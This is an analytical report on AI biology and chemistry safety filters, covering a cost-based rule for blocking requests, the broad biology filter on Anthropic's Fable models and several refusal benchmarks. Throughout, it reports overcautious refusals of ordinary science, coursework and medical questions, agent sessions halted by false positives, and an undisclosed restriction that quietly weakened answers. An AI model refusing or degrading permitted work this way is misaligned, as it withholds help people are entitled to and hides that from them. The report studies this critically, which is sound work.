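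Chemists doing ordinary work would still notice the filter. It blocked or held 25.1% of requests to make or acquire ordinary compounds, mostly because someone would have to do further checks on the identity or source of 86 of the 410 compounds before the work could go ahead.

The high detection rate also depends heavily on official lists, which contributed to the flags for 59 of the 82 regulated compounds. In a separate historical test, the researchers used only the structural and physical comparisons, with regulatory records from before each compound was regulated. These comparisons detected 57 of 58 compounds whose core structure already appeared in the records, but only 33 of 49 with a new core structure. Adding the predictions of biological activity reduced total detections from 90 to 89.

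The test requests came from fixed templates whose wording the researchers had examined during development, so real chemists' questions may be harder to classify. The researchers have not yet tested the system with live laboratory tools. The system also depends heavily on its action classifier, because a request classed as descriptive or protective passes even when the compound is flagged. In the main test, the classifier never put a request to make or acquire something in either of those classes. Among requests that combined several actions, it put 17 of 4,920 in one of those classes, but never for both wordings of the same request, so none passed for that reason.

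## How cautious should the filter be, and what does caution cost?

ChemGuard-MS, the experimental chemistry filter, blocked or held a quarter of the requests to make or acquire ordinary compounds. Whether that is too many depends on how much each delay hinders a chemist and how much harm the filter prevents. A simple rule from decision theory compares the two. Under this rule, when the possible harm is very large, a filter can be justified even if nearly all its flags are wrong. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a biology filter of roughly that kind in June 2026.

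### A rule for blocking

Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, given all the information the system has about it. C_block measures how bad it is to stop a harmless request, and C_miss measures how bad it is to let a harmful one through.

Blocking does damage only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_block. Answering does damage only if the request is harmful, so its expected cost is *p* × C_miss. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

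*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_block

which rearranges to

*p* > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

If blocking a harmless request is as bad as allowing a harmful one, the filter should block only requests with a more than 50% chance of being harmful. If allowing a harmful request is 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, that threshold falls to 0.1%, and the filter should block even a request that has a 99.8% chance of being harmless.

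For biological weapons, C_miss is a huge loss multiplied by a small chance of causing it. Suppose an attack would do $100 billion of damage, and one harmful answer in 10,000 leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened. C_miss is then $10 million. If a wrongful refusal costs a user $10, the threshold is about one in a million. The dollar figures here and below are invented.

Fallback lowers C_block. If C_block falls to $1, the threshold drops to about one in ten million, so the provider can justify a much wider filter.

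But the weaker model may also help an attacker, so with a fallback, C_miss is only the extra harm that the stronger model's answer would do. If the weaker model gives an attacker half as much help as the stronger one, C_miss falls to $5 million and the threshold rises to one in five million. Fallback therefore justifies flagging more requests only when it reduces the cost to honest users by a larger factor than it reduces C_miss.

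For a textbook question, the two models and any search engine would give much the same answer, so C_miss is close to zero. The threshold for refusing is then close to 1, and the system should answer even if the user seems suspicious.

Applying the rule exactly would require a well-calibrated estimate of *p*, which nobody has for harms this rare. To check whether requests rated at one in a million are harmful that often, a provider would need many millions of such requests and knowledge of the intentions behind them. In practice, providers choose a threshold by testing and judgement. The rule is still useful for working out what they would have to believe for that threshold to make sense.

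### Ten catches and 10,000 wrongful blocks

A filter that catches 99% of harmful biology requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would be far better than any published guard model in LatchBio's biology test. If ten in a million requests were harmful, it would catch 9.9 of them on average. It would also block about 10,000 harmless requests, so only about one in a thousand of its flags would be correct.

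The filter is still worth running if a miss costs more than about 1,010 times as much as a wrongful block. If a miss costs $10 million and a wrongful block costs $10, the filter prevents $99 million of expected harm at a cost of $100,000.

The result depends heavily on the number of harmful requests, which is also invented. If only ten in a billion were harmful, the same filter would prevent about $99,000 of expected harm per million requests and roughly break even.

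A filter can also be worthwhile overall and still be too wide. Suppose the provider lowers the threshold until recall reaches 99.9% and the false-positive rate rises to 50%. The filter then blocks another 490,000 harmless requests and catches, on average, 0.09 more harmful ones, which prevents a further $900,000 of expected harm. If each wrongful block is a refusal costing $10, the change costs $4.9 million, more than the harm it prevents. If blocked requests go to a weaker model instead, at a cost of $1 per wrongful block, the change costs $490,000 and is worth making, provided the weaker model gives attackers little help.

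### Averages that hide the scientists

Providers usually publish refusal rates for all their traffic, of which biology may be a tiny part. The rate for one group of users is:

group's refusal rate = overall refusal rate × group's share of refusals / group's share of traffic

Cunningham and colleagues' final system refuses 0.05% of requests overall. If all those refusals fall on a group that sends 1% of the requests, the system refuses 5% of that group's requests. If half of them do, it refuses 2.5%.

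Fable 5 also launched with a restriction on AI research, which raises the same problem. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. If one request in a thousand came from people doing that research, it could affect 30% of those requests.

Users also weren't told about the AI-research restriction. The model still answered, but with measures that made it less effective. In biology, by contrast, Anthropic told users whenever a weaker model had taken over. A hidden restriction has a higher C_block than a visible one because users who don't know about it may rely on poor work instead of checking the answer or trying another tool.

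### The safety margin

When Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, it published a diagram of what the filter blocks. The filter is meant to stop clearly harmful and dual-use requests, as well as a safety margin of similar requests that are very likely benign.

A filter can follow the rule and still block requests that are very likely harmless. A request with a 99.9% chance of being harmless has a *p* of 0.001, which is a thousand times a threshold of one in a million. Whether blocking it is sensible depends on C_miss, and so on how much the answer would help an attacker.

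A margin can also protect against disguised requests. Suppose a classifier gives a dangerous request a score of 0.6, and careful rewording lowers it to 0.45. The reworded request would get past a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.4. However, the lower threshold also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.4 and 0.5. A classifier that is harder to fool needs less of a margin. Anthropic used this reasoning for the cybersecurity filter on Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, choosing a "temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks" while it worked on reducing false positives.

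### Fable 5 at launch

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, most biology and chemistry requests fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model at the time. Anthropic reported that its filters together triggered a fallback in under 5% of sessions, but gave no figure for biology alone. If 3% of sessions had involved biology and nearly all of them had triggered a fallback, the total could still have been under 5%, and a biologist would almost never have reached Fable 5.

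According to Anthropic, Fable 5 scored about as well as the older Opus 4.8 on tests where its classifiers triggered. The fallback therefore left a biologist who chose Fable 5 for its scientific ability with roughly the older model's performance.

The rerouting drew a swift backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Engadget's *Anthropic says Opus 5 can nearly match its top-performing model* reports that many users found the restrictions heavy-handed and the model unusable for some tasks. An anonymous biologist's guest post for Cremieux, *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, complains that the safeguards caught questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* says the blocks became a running joke and quotes one observer's quip that Fable 5 "still refuses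 to answer how babies are made". None of these accounts measures how often the filter blocked such questions.

Some fallbacks do more harm than weakening one answer. The Next Web also reports that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task because of harmless requests. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps on a task, so a single false positive can waste all the work before it. In Anthropic's own testing on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable 5 got zero for any task in which a safeguard intervened.

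The filter also made independent testing harder. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that flagged prompts went to Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own apps, including its programming tool Claude Code. Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

Business customers also gave up some privacy. Anthropic required 30-day storage of all traffic to models of this class, to help it detect attacks spread over many requests and identify false positives. In September it announced a system that keeps the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure, and it let eligible customers use the model without storage until the system was ready.

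### The August update

A US government order took Fable 5 offline for a time soon after launch. After it returned, Anthropic kept the broad biology filter until August 7, when the company announced an update that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. After retraining the classifier, it checked that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

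Anthropic did not publish the share of harmful requests that the new classifier misses, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a more accurate classifier and how much from accepting more risk. Anthropic attributes the improvement to the classifier becoming better at telling benign queries from dual-use ones.

People asking everyday questions gained most. Fable 5 could now help many more of them interpret lab results, understand symptoms or study biology. It could also give healthcare professionals more support with clinical tasks. But Anthropic still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

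The blocking rule can account for both the launch filter and the update. Suppose that 900,000 of the million biology requests are everyday questions and 100,000 are about research, and that all ten harmful requests are in the research group. A fallback costs $1 for an everyday question and $20 for a research question, and C_miss is still $10 million.

| Requests | Harmful | Expected harm from answering one | Average cost of one fallback | Cheaper choice |
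|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000, if the classifier recognises only the topic | 10 | $100 | About $3 | Fall back |
| 900,000 everyday questions | 0 | $0 | $1 | Answer |
| 100,000 research questions | 10 | $1,000 | $20 | Fall back |

A classifier that recognises only the topic can't tell a question about pregnancy from one about virus design, and on these figures it should send both to the weaker model. Once it can tell them apart, it should let the everyday questions through, even if C_block and C_miss stay the same. So the strange blocks at launch could have been the best use of a crude classifier, but that doesn't settle whether Anthropic should have launched with one.

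The example also shows that an 85% reduction in fallbacks might not help researchers at all. If all one million requests triggered a fallback before the update and 150,000 did afterwards, those 150,000 could include all 100,000 research questions, along with 50,000 everyday ones in the safety margin.

In August, Anthropic said that all biology-related fallbacks had fallen by 85%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, gives the same figure for fallbacks on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two claims are not equivalent. If a tenth of the original fallbacks came from research and none of those changed, an 85% reduction in the rest would lower the total by only 76.5%.

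### From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2

Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, kept the revised biology filter, and requests about life-science research still went to an Opus model. Anthropic had tested the unrestricted version, Mythos 5.1, partly with an exercise that paired biologists with AI experts to see whether the model could match human specialists. Mythos 5.1 was more capable than its predecessor but did not reach the next risk tier in the company's safety policy, so Anthropic kept the same safeguards.

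The company loosened its cybersecurity filter further. Fable 5.1 could look for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them, and Anthropic expected about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. Security professionals could therefore use the public model for some of their work again, while life scientists had to wait for an access program. One possible reason for the difference is that finding a flaw and exploiting it are fairly distinct steps, whereas a vaccine maker and an attacker may both need to grow the same virus.

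Later that month, Anthropic extended the Fable models' expanded biology safeguards to a cheaper model, Claude Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, had come out in July. Biology questions to Opus 5 did not trigger a fallback because Anthropic considered it less dangerous in that field, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. That made it a suitable fallback for Fable.

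Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons but not new ones, and found that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in this area. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday work, so the filter now affects many people who never chose the top model. In early November, Opus 5.5 answered only slightly more than half of SecureBio's benign and borderline prompts.

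Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that Opus models still answer many biology queries and that teams whose legitimate work is affected can apply for adjusted safeguards. In most Claude applications, flagged biology queries go to Opus 5 automatically. Developers who connect their own software to the model must set up this fallback themselves.

While Opus 5 has remained the biology fallback, Fable has improved quickly. Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific research tasks, gives a rough idea of the gap:

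| Fable version | Fable's score | Score of Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 24.7% | 29.0% |
| Fable 5.1 | 52.6% | 29.0% |
| Fable 5.2 | 74.6% | 29.0% |

The difference in the first row is within the margin of error, so in August a scientist sent to Opus 5 may have lost very little on work of this kind. By November, Fable's score was more than twice the fallback's. If the gap is similar in biology, C_block has risen sharply for researchers even though the filter has hardly changed. The danger may also have risen, since a more capable model could give an attacker more help.

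The benchmark covers many sciences and does not measure the filter's full downside. Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards, scored 75.3%, almost the same as Fable 5.2. Either few tasks triggered the filters or the fallback handled those tasks well.

### Do the filters slow medicine?

The guest post on Cremieux makes the most detailed case against Anthropic's approach. Its author argues that AI could greatly speed up the discovery and testing of new therapies over the coming decades, and that alarm about biological risk could lead to strict rules that stop this. Much of the post is about government regulation, but the author also asks what would happen if every new model had Fable 5's launch filter. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI developers, sponsored the post, and the argument draws on the company's essays.

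Anthropic's own results support the claim that the filters withhold something valuable. Its protein designers used Mythos 5 to do parts of drug design about ten times faster, and nine of the study's 14 targets yielded strong candidates. Mythos 5.1 designed proteins meant to attach to 12 targets in the body, and nearly half of the designs worked in laboratory tests, compared with a typical 10–15%. Molecular design is one of the fields that Fable still passes to a weaker model, so a wrongful block could set a drug company back by weeks.

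However, these are early steps in making a medicine, and the post's author thinks reasoning is rarely the bottleneck in biology. Researchers have to wait for experiments and clinical trials, which even a very intelligent model can't replace. If that is right, the filters delay medicine less than the author fears. An attacker would also have to wait for experiments, so the same argument lowers C_miss. If both costs fall in the same proportion, the blocking threshold doesn't change.

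The author's challenge to Anthropic's evidence is stronger. The author argues that all technology is dual-use, so anyone who wants to restrict a particular one should have to show that it is unusually dangerous. Anthropic's summaries of its biological risk tests don't let outsiders inspect the questions, the settings or the model's answers. The author doubts, for example, that a high score on a multiple-choice virology test is good evidence of real danger.

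To check Anthropic's standards, the author examined BioMysteryBench, a set of biology problems the company had shared with other researchers, and found several apparent errors. For example, one question asked which human organ a dataset came from when the genes belonged to a mouse. The author didn't check every problem and accepts that some of the criticisms may be mistaken. Errors in a general biology test are also weak evidence about separate tests of weapons risk. But the complaint about secrecy is fair, because C_miss influences the rule more than any other number and outsiders can't verify Anthropic's view of it.

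Anthropic bases that view on its capability assessments. It also cites the 2026 threat assessment in which the US intelligence community judged that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. This is evidence that capable attackers exist, but it doesn't show how many of them would use a public chatbot or how much the answers would add to what their own scientists know.

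The two positions lead to different filters mainly because they imply different values of C_miss. In the example above, the expected harm from answering a research question was $1,000 and a fallback cost $20, so the fallback was clearly better. A critic who thinks the model gives attackers only a hundredth as much real help would put the expected harm at $10, in which case the system should answer. On the critic's figures, even a classifier that recognised only the topic should let biology requests through, because the average harm per request would be $1 and the average cost of a fallback about $3.

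The post also argues that AI and biology both advance gradually, which leaves time to respond to problems as they appear. Responding this way works well when early failures are small. A company can learn from a minor cyberattack and tighten its filter, but the first serious failure in biology might be a pandemic. But a company that waits for certainty before loosening its filter will never loosen it, and Anthropic's August update narrowed a filter without proof that the risk had gone.

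### Would a later release have been better?

Anthropic defends the launch filter by arguing that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by "weeks or months".

Under the blocking rule, this is a good argument for the first few weeks. C_block measures what a user loses compared with the alternative. If the alternative was no Fable 5 at all, a biologist sent to Opus 4.8 lost almost nothing, because Opus 4.8 was already available. With C_block near zero, the threshold is near zero too, and blocking almost all of biology is reasonable. Programmers and other users got the new model early. The main people who lost something were those whose tasks failed halfway because of an unexpected block.

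The update arrived 59 days after launch, which fits Anthropic's account. But the company also decided when to start work on the finer classifier and when to release the model. Its argument shows that a broad filter was better than a delay, given the classifier it had in June, but not that Anthropic had to face that choice.

For professional researchers, the argument has weakened over time. On November 9, five months after the first launch, Anthropic was still sending many biology requests from a new model to Opus 5. By then researchers could reasonably compare the filter with a narrower one, or with access for people whose identity and purpose the company had checked, rather than with a delay of weeks or months.

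Such checks lower *p*, so they could change the result even with the same classifier and the same estimate of C_miss. In the example, one research request in 10,000 was harmful. If checks reduced that to one in ten million among verified scientists, the expected harm from answering a question would be $1, well below the $20 cost of a fallback.

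## How often do the filters miss hazards and block ordinary science?

Outsiders can't count the dangerous requests that a provider's filter lets through, but they can send it test prompts and record the refusals. Three groups published biology benchmarks of this kind between May and July 2026. Refusal rates on hazardous prompts ranged from almost zero to 100%, and the systems that refused the most hazardous prompts usually refused more harmless ones too. On one benchmark, most systems refused ordinary research more often than hidden hazards.

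None of these figures measures how often a working biologist gets blocked. Many of the prompts are close to the line between allowed and forbidden, where filters are most likely to make mistakes.

### Direct questions

The largest set comes from SecureBio. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, explain that 15 specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and that reviewers had to approve each one by consensus over three rounds. The prompts fall into three tiers:

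| Tier | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow set of the most dangerous topics | Nobody, except specially vetted people who test safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including 60 prompts close to the boundary | Everyone |

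The first two tiers form BioTIER-refuse, where a model earns credit for refusing because the user is assumed to be anonymous. The third tier forms BioTIER-permit, where a model earns credit for answering. One harmless prompt is a question about how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection.

SecureBio sent each prompt ten times, without tools or any earlier conversation. If the provider's software reported a block, the response counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three small language models voted on whether the response contained the specific information the user had asked for. A response that gave this information with a warning still counted as an answer, but one that gave only general background counted as a refusal. The three models agreed on about 96% of the answers.

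Between April and early July 2026, SecureBio tested 52 models from 10 developers. Refusal rates for hazardous prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1%. Only 10 of the 398 hazardous prompts were refused by every model in at least seven of the ten runs.

Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were Claude models. Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. But Claude Opus 4.8 refused almost as many hazardous prompts as Sonnet 4.6 (94.9%) and still answered at least 86% of the harmless ones, so the trade-off between refusing hazardous prompts and answering harmless ones is not fixed.

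SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that overcautious models mostly misjudge questions at the edge of risk, and the published breakdown largely supports this. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused 23 of the 60 harmless prompts close to the boundary. It still usually refused 10 of the other 84, or about one in eight, which covered subjects such as protein engineering and structural biology.

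Prompts on one hazardous theme, which SecureBio has not named, got past nearly every safeguard. The theme accounted for more than 40% of the misses by each of the four strictest models, and 36 of the 52 models answered every prompt on it. SecureBio calls this a blind spot, but developers may consider the topic less dangerous than SecureBio does. A refusal score doesn't show which explanation is correct.

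### The same task with a different protein

BioTIER's harmless prompts tend to be shorter and more conceptual than its hazardous ones, so a model could partly separate the two by style. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by using matched sets of three prompts that describe the same protein-design task with different targets. In one set, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a human protein (benign), a tuberculosis protein (borderline) or a bacterial toxin (dual-use). Fixed rules based on public databases and official lists of dangerous organisms determine which of the three categories a prompt falls into.

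The benchmark has 47 such sets, or 141 prompts. Researchers at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence ran 19 models five times on each prompt. Three language models, from companies that had no model in the original test, graded nearly all the responses. They used a five-step scale of full help, partial help, deflection, outright refusal, and empty or irrelevant text. "Strict refusal" combines deflection and outright refusal.

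Here are the strict refusal rates for seven of the models:

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
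| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.132 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.004 |

Youden's J measures how well a test separates two groups:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

A model would score 1 if it refused every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 if it refused both kinds at the same rate, including if it refused every prompt or none.

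The researchers also wrote 15 openly harmful requests, with no medical or defensive purpose, to check whether each model would refuse anything. Seven models refused every time. Three others, including Llama 3.3 70B, refused only once in 75 attempts.

### Why the refusal rate misranks models

Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate, but it refused benign prompts almost as often as dual-use ones, so its refusals are a poor indicator of danger. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. It refused most of the dual-use prompts and very few benign ones, which gave it the highest J of all 19 models.

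The overall rate also depends on the mix of prompts. Grok's 46.3% is an average over three tiers of equal size. If 99 in every 100 prompts were benign and one was dual-use, the same behaviour would produce an overall rate of 3.8%.

The overall refusal rate can be a misleading measure of safety. It rose from 75.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.9% for Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt. Of the 23 prompts that only Opus 4.7 refused, 21 were benign and two were borderline, and J fell by about two-thirds.

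A refusal rate also does not measure partial help. Gemini 3.1 Pro strictly refused 17.0% of dual-use prompts, helped fully with 16.2% and helped partly with 64.3%. Weidener and colleagues have not yet analysed the partial answers, which could range from usable protocols with disclaimers to harmless background.

One problem with Youden's J is that it depends on which prompts count as hazardous. Gemini's J rises from 0.132 to 0.922 if the 15 openly harmful prompts replace the dual-use tier. The paper ranks models by J calculated with the dual-use tier, while Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* leaderboard uses the openly harmful prompts.

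J also gives both errors equal weight, although missing a hazard may do far more harm than blocking a harmless request. In SecureBio's early November tests, Claude Opus 5.5 missed about 1% of BioTIER's hazards and refused 43% of its harmless prompts. Grok 4.7 missed about 20% of the hazards and refused roughly 2% of the harmless prompts. Grok does clearly better on J, scoring about 0.78 to Claude's 0.56.

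The costs can reverse that ranking. With the earlier invented figures of ten harmful requests in a million, $10 million per miss and $10 per wrongful refusal, Grok's extra misses would cost about $19 per request on average and Opus's extra refusals about $4, so Opus, the stricter system, would be the better choice. With only ten harmful requests in a billion, the extra misses would cost about two cents per request, and Grok would be by far the better choice.

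### Hazards hidden in the data

Scientists also use models as agents, which can open files and run analyses over many steps. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents. The team, mainly from American Wetware and LatchBio, had 14 experts write 107 tasks, most with data attached.

The 61 "Routine" tasks are adapted from published research. The 46 "Red-Team" tasks are fictional, and their danger becomes clear only when the agent analyses the data. LatchBio later used part of this benchmark to test published guard models.

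The researchers ran 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives a model its files and tools. Each combination attempted every task three times, and 4,627 of the 5,136 runs produced a verdict. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on Red-Team tasks. Claude Opus models were the strictest on both. Nearly every combination refused Routine tasks more often than Red-Team ones, and the gap grew as the work required stricter laboratory containment, at least up to biosafety level 3 of 4.

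For most combinations, the provider's filter produced more refusals than the model did. With GPT-5.5, the filter stopped 40% of Routine attempts before they reached the model. The model refused another 4%, or about 7% of those that reached it.

Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters respond to surface wording, citing a correlation of 0.91 between refusal rates on the two sets of tasks across the 16 combinations. This is weak evidence by itself, because a generally cautious system would refuse more of both sets whatever triggered its refusals. The higher refusal rate on Routine tasks is better evidence, because a filter that detected the actual danger would refuse those tasks less often than the other set.

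But the benchmark's design made that result more likely. The Routine tasks contain many alarming terms, such as "pathogen", while the experts wrote the Red-Team tasks to avoid obvious ones. The benchmark therefore shows that filters can mistake each kind of task for the other, but not how often they do so with real requests.

In a second version of the test, the agents had to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of Red-Team tasks, compared with 13% when they were asked to do the work. Wintermute and colleagues see this as a preliminary sign that reasoning can uncover hidden hazards. But in one GPT-5.5 combination, the model itself refused 20% of attempts at Routine tasks, compared with 4% in the first version. Asking the model to look for danger may have made it more likely to refuse tasks of every kind.

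### One model, several verdicts

Ten models appear in both BioTIER and RefusalBench. The table compares five of them, which the two teams tested within about a month of each other, and some look like different products. BioTIER's figures for harmless prompts are given here as refusals, to match RefusalBench:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused, BioTIER | Benign prompts refused, RefusalBench | Hazardous prompts refused, BioTIER | Dual-use prompts refused, RefusalBench |
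|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.3% | 76.6% | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% or less | 57.9% | 67.2% | 87.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 2–5% | 3.0% | 80.2% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% or less | 3.8% | 45.5% | 17.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2% or less | 91.5% | Under 30% | 95.3% |

The kind of request probably explains much of the difference for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Many of BioTIER's harmless prompts are short questions about how something works, while RefusalBench's are requests for a detailed design method. GPT-5.5 also refused 44% of the Routine research tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal. A model with a high BioTIER-permit score can therefore answer almost all of a student's questions and still be unreliable for a scientist's daily work.

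This explanation doesn't work for Kimi K2.6, which refused far fewer of BioTIER's hazardous prompts than of RefusalBench's benign ones. The difference may come from the settings or the service the testers used to access the model. Until someone reproduces one of the two results, neither reliably shows how Kimi K2.6 handles biology.

### Scores that change after release

SecureBio has found that a model's score can also change on identical prompts within weeks. It repeated the test on four models in July while finishing the BioTIER paper, and SecureBio now runs it regularly. These are the main results:

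| Model | Test dates in 2026 | Hazards refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May 11 and July 2 | 45.5% → 73.5% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| GPT-5.5 | May 11 and July 2 | 67.2% → 52.3% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| Grok 4.20 | May 12 and July 2 | 80.2% → 68.0% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28 and July 2 | 94.9% → 95.0% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
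| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 29 and November 5 | About 99% both times | 37.3% → 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October and early November | 88.5% → about 80% | 97–99% throughout |

Gemini's rise came with a switch to system-level blocks, and it is the best evidence here that a provider can strengthen a filter without blocking much more ordinary biology. The November changes also came from system-level blocks. Anthropic says it has kept reducing its classifiers' false positives since the release of Fable 5.1, and Opus 5.5's higher score on harmless prompts is consistent with this.

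Opus 5.5's October score also complicates SecureBio's earlier conclusion about borderline questions. A score of 37.3% means that the model refused the equivalent of 90 of the 144 harmless prompts. Only 60 of the 144 prompts are borderline, so at least 30 of the refusals must have been for biology questions that SecureBio considers clearly safe. By November, refusals had fallen to about 62.

In its summary of the BioTIER paper, SecureBio wrote that over-refusal of legitimate science was a problem in a minority of generally available models. That was a fair reading of the 52 models the paper tested, but BioTIER, RefusalBench and BioSecBench-Refusal all left out Fable 5, with its broad biology filter.

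A model's rank depends on which models it is compared with and when. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks its own model second of 13 on BioTIER-refuse, with 64.6%, but at least 15 models in SecureBio's larger comparison scored higher.

### Filter or model?

When a system-level block stops a request, outsiders don't learn what the model would have done. SecureBio and Wintermute's team could identify many blocks from a code or a standard message in the response, but they couldn't tell from these which part of the moderation layer was responsible. LatchBio acknowledges that its benchmark couldn't separate classifiers from other system-level components.

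RefusalBench likewise cannot separate refusals by Anthropic's models from those by an external filter. Its graders gave safety policy as the reason for 99.8% of the Claude models' strict refusals, which suggests a standard response instead of case-by-case reasoning. The researchers also tested five models with different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The two Claude models' refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while the other three models' rates changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points. An external filter would explain this stability, but Weidener and colleagues attribute the refusals only to Anthropic's service as a whole.

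A provider's description of its filter may not be enough to tell whether the filter caused a refusal. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports refusals of medical exam questions and of standard descriptions of inherited metabolic diseases. The researchers couldn't tell whether the biology classifier was responsible, because this content looked nothing like the dual-use research that Anthropic had described as its target. The classifier is still the most likely cause, since Anthropic had also said that the classifier would catch most biology requests at launch.

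Filter blocks can distort tests that don't measure refusal. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides its questions in stories, recorded a filter block on 585 of 600 attempts with Claude Fable 5.1. On the 14 questions that got through, the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 out of 1. Counting blocks as wrong answers would have put one of the strongest models near the bottom of a leaderboard.

Refusals also affect scores on tests of dangerous knowledge. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its biology capability tests, so it corrects the scores for refusals before comparing models.

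### Disputed labels and small samples

The benchmarks differ on what a filter should block. RefusalBench puts the design of a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin in its dual-use tier, so refusing it raises a model's J. BioSecBench-Refusal classes a similar request, to design peptides (short proteins) that bind to a cobra toxin, as Routine because it resembles published work on antivenoms, so refusing it counts against the model.

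The Claude models have a perfect record on RefusalBench's dual-use tier, but if much of that tier is legitimate defensive research, some of their refusals are false positives. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that independent experts would have to judge whether refusals of borderline requests were warranted. Wintermute and colleagues say that no single refusal profile is correct, because a public chatbot and a service for verified scientists should have different limits.

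Graders also make mistakes. Quan and colleagues had two people label 200 responses as refusals or answers, and the two agreed on only 90.5%. In RefusalBench's test of different system prompts, one replacement grader marked 58.1% of the responses it graded as empty or irrelevant, although many contained long technical answers. The researchers did not count responses with that label as refusals in this test. The paper is inconsistent about whether such responses count as strict refusals in the main test.

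The samples are small, and running the same prompt again adds less information than a new prompt would. For Opus 4.6's 33.3% refusal rate on benign prompts, RefusalBench gives a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 40%, which treats all five runs of each prompt as independent. If the model responded the same way in all five runs of a prompt, the effective sample would be 47 prompts and the interval would be roughly 22% to 48%. Opus 4.7's rate of 76.6% is far outside both intervals, but differences of a few points between models are weak evidence that the models differ.

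Each team also has its own view of the problem. SecureBio works on biosecurity and tests models for AI developers. Several AI companies helped pay for BioTIER, though Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no role in the prompts or the analysis. The other two teams write mainly as users whose research gets interrupted. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, a co-author of BioSecBench-Refusal, says of his work with leading models that "my daily experience is one of frustration".

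RefusalBench's 141 main prompts are public, so outsiders can check their labels. SecureBio shares BioTIER only on request, and LatchBio restricts access to nearly all of BioSecBench-Refusal. These restrictions keep hazardous prompts out of circulation and make it harder for developers to train on the test, but few people can check the labels.

The benchmarks don't measure how much harm a missed request would do. BioTIER counts an answer as a miss even if the information is wrong, so its scores may overstate what an attacker would gain. But neither BioTIER nor RefusalBench includes jailbreaks or long conversations, and a determined attacker could use both.

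### Where the benchmarks agree

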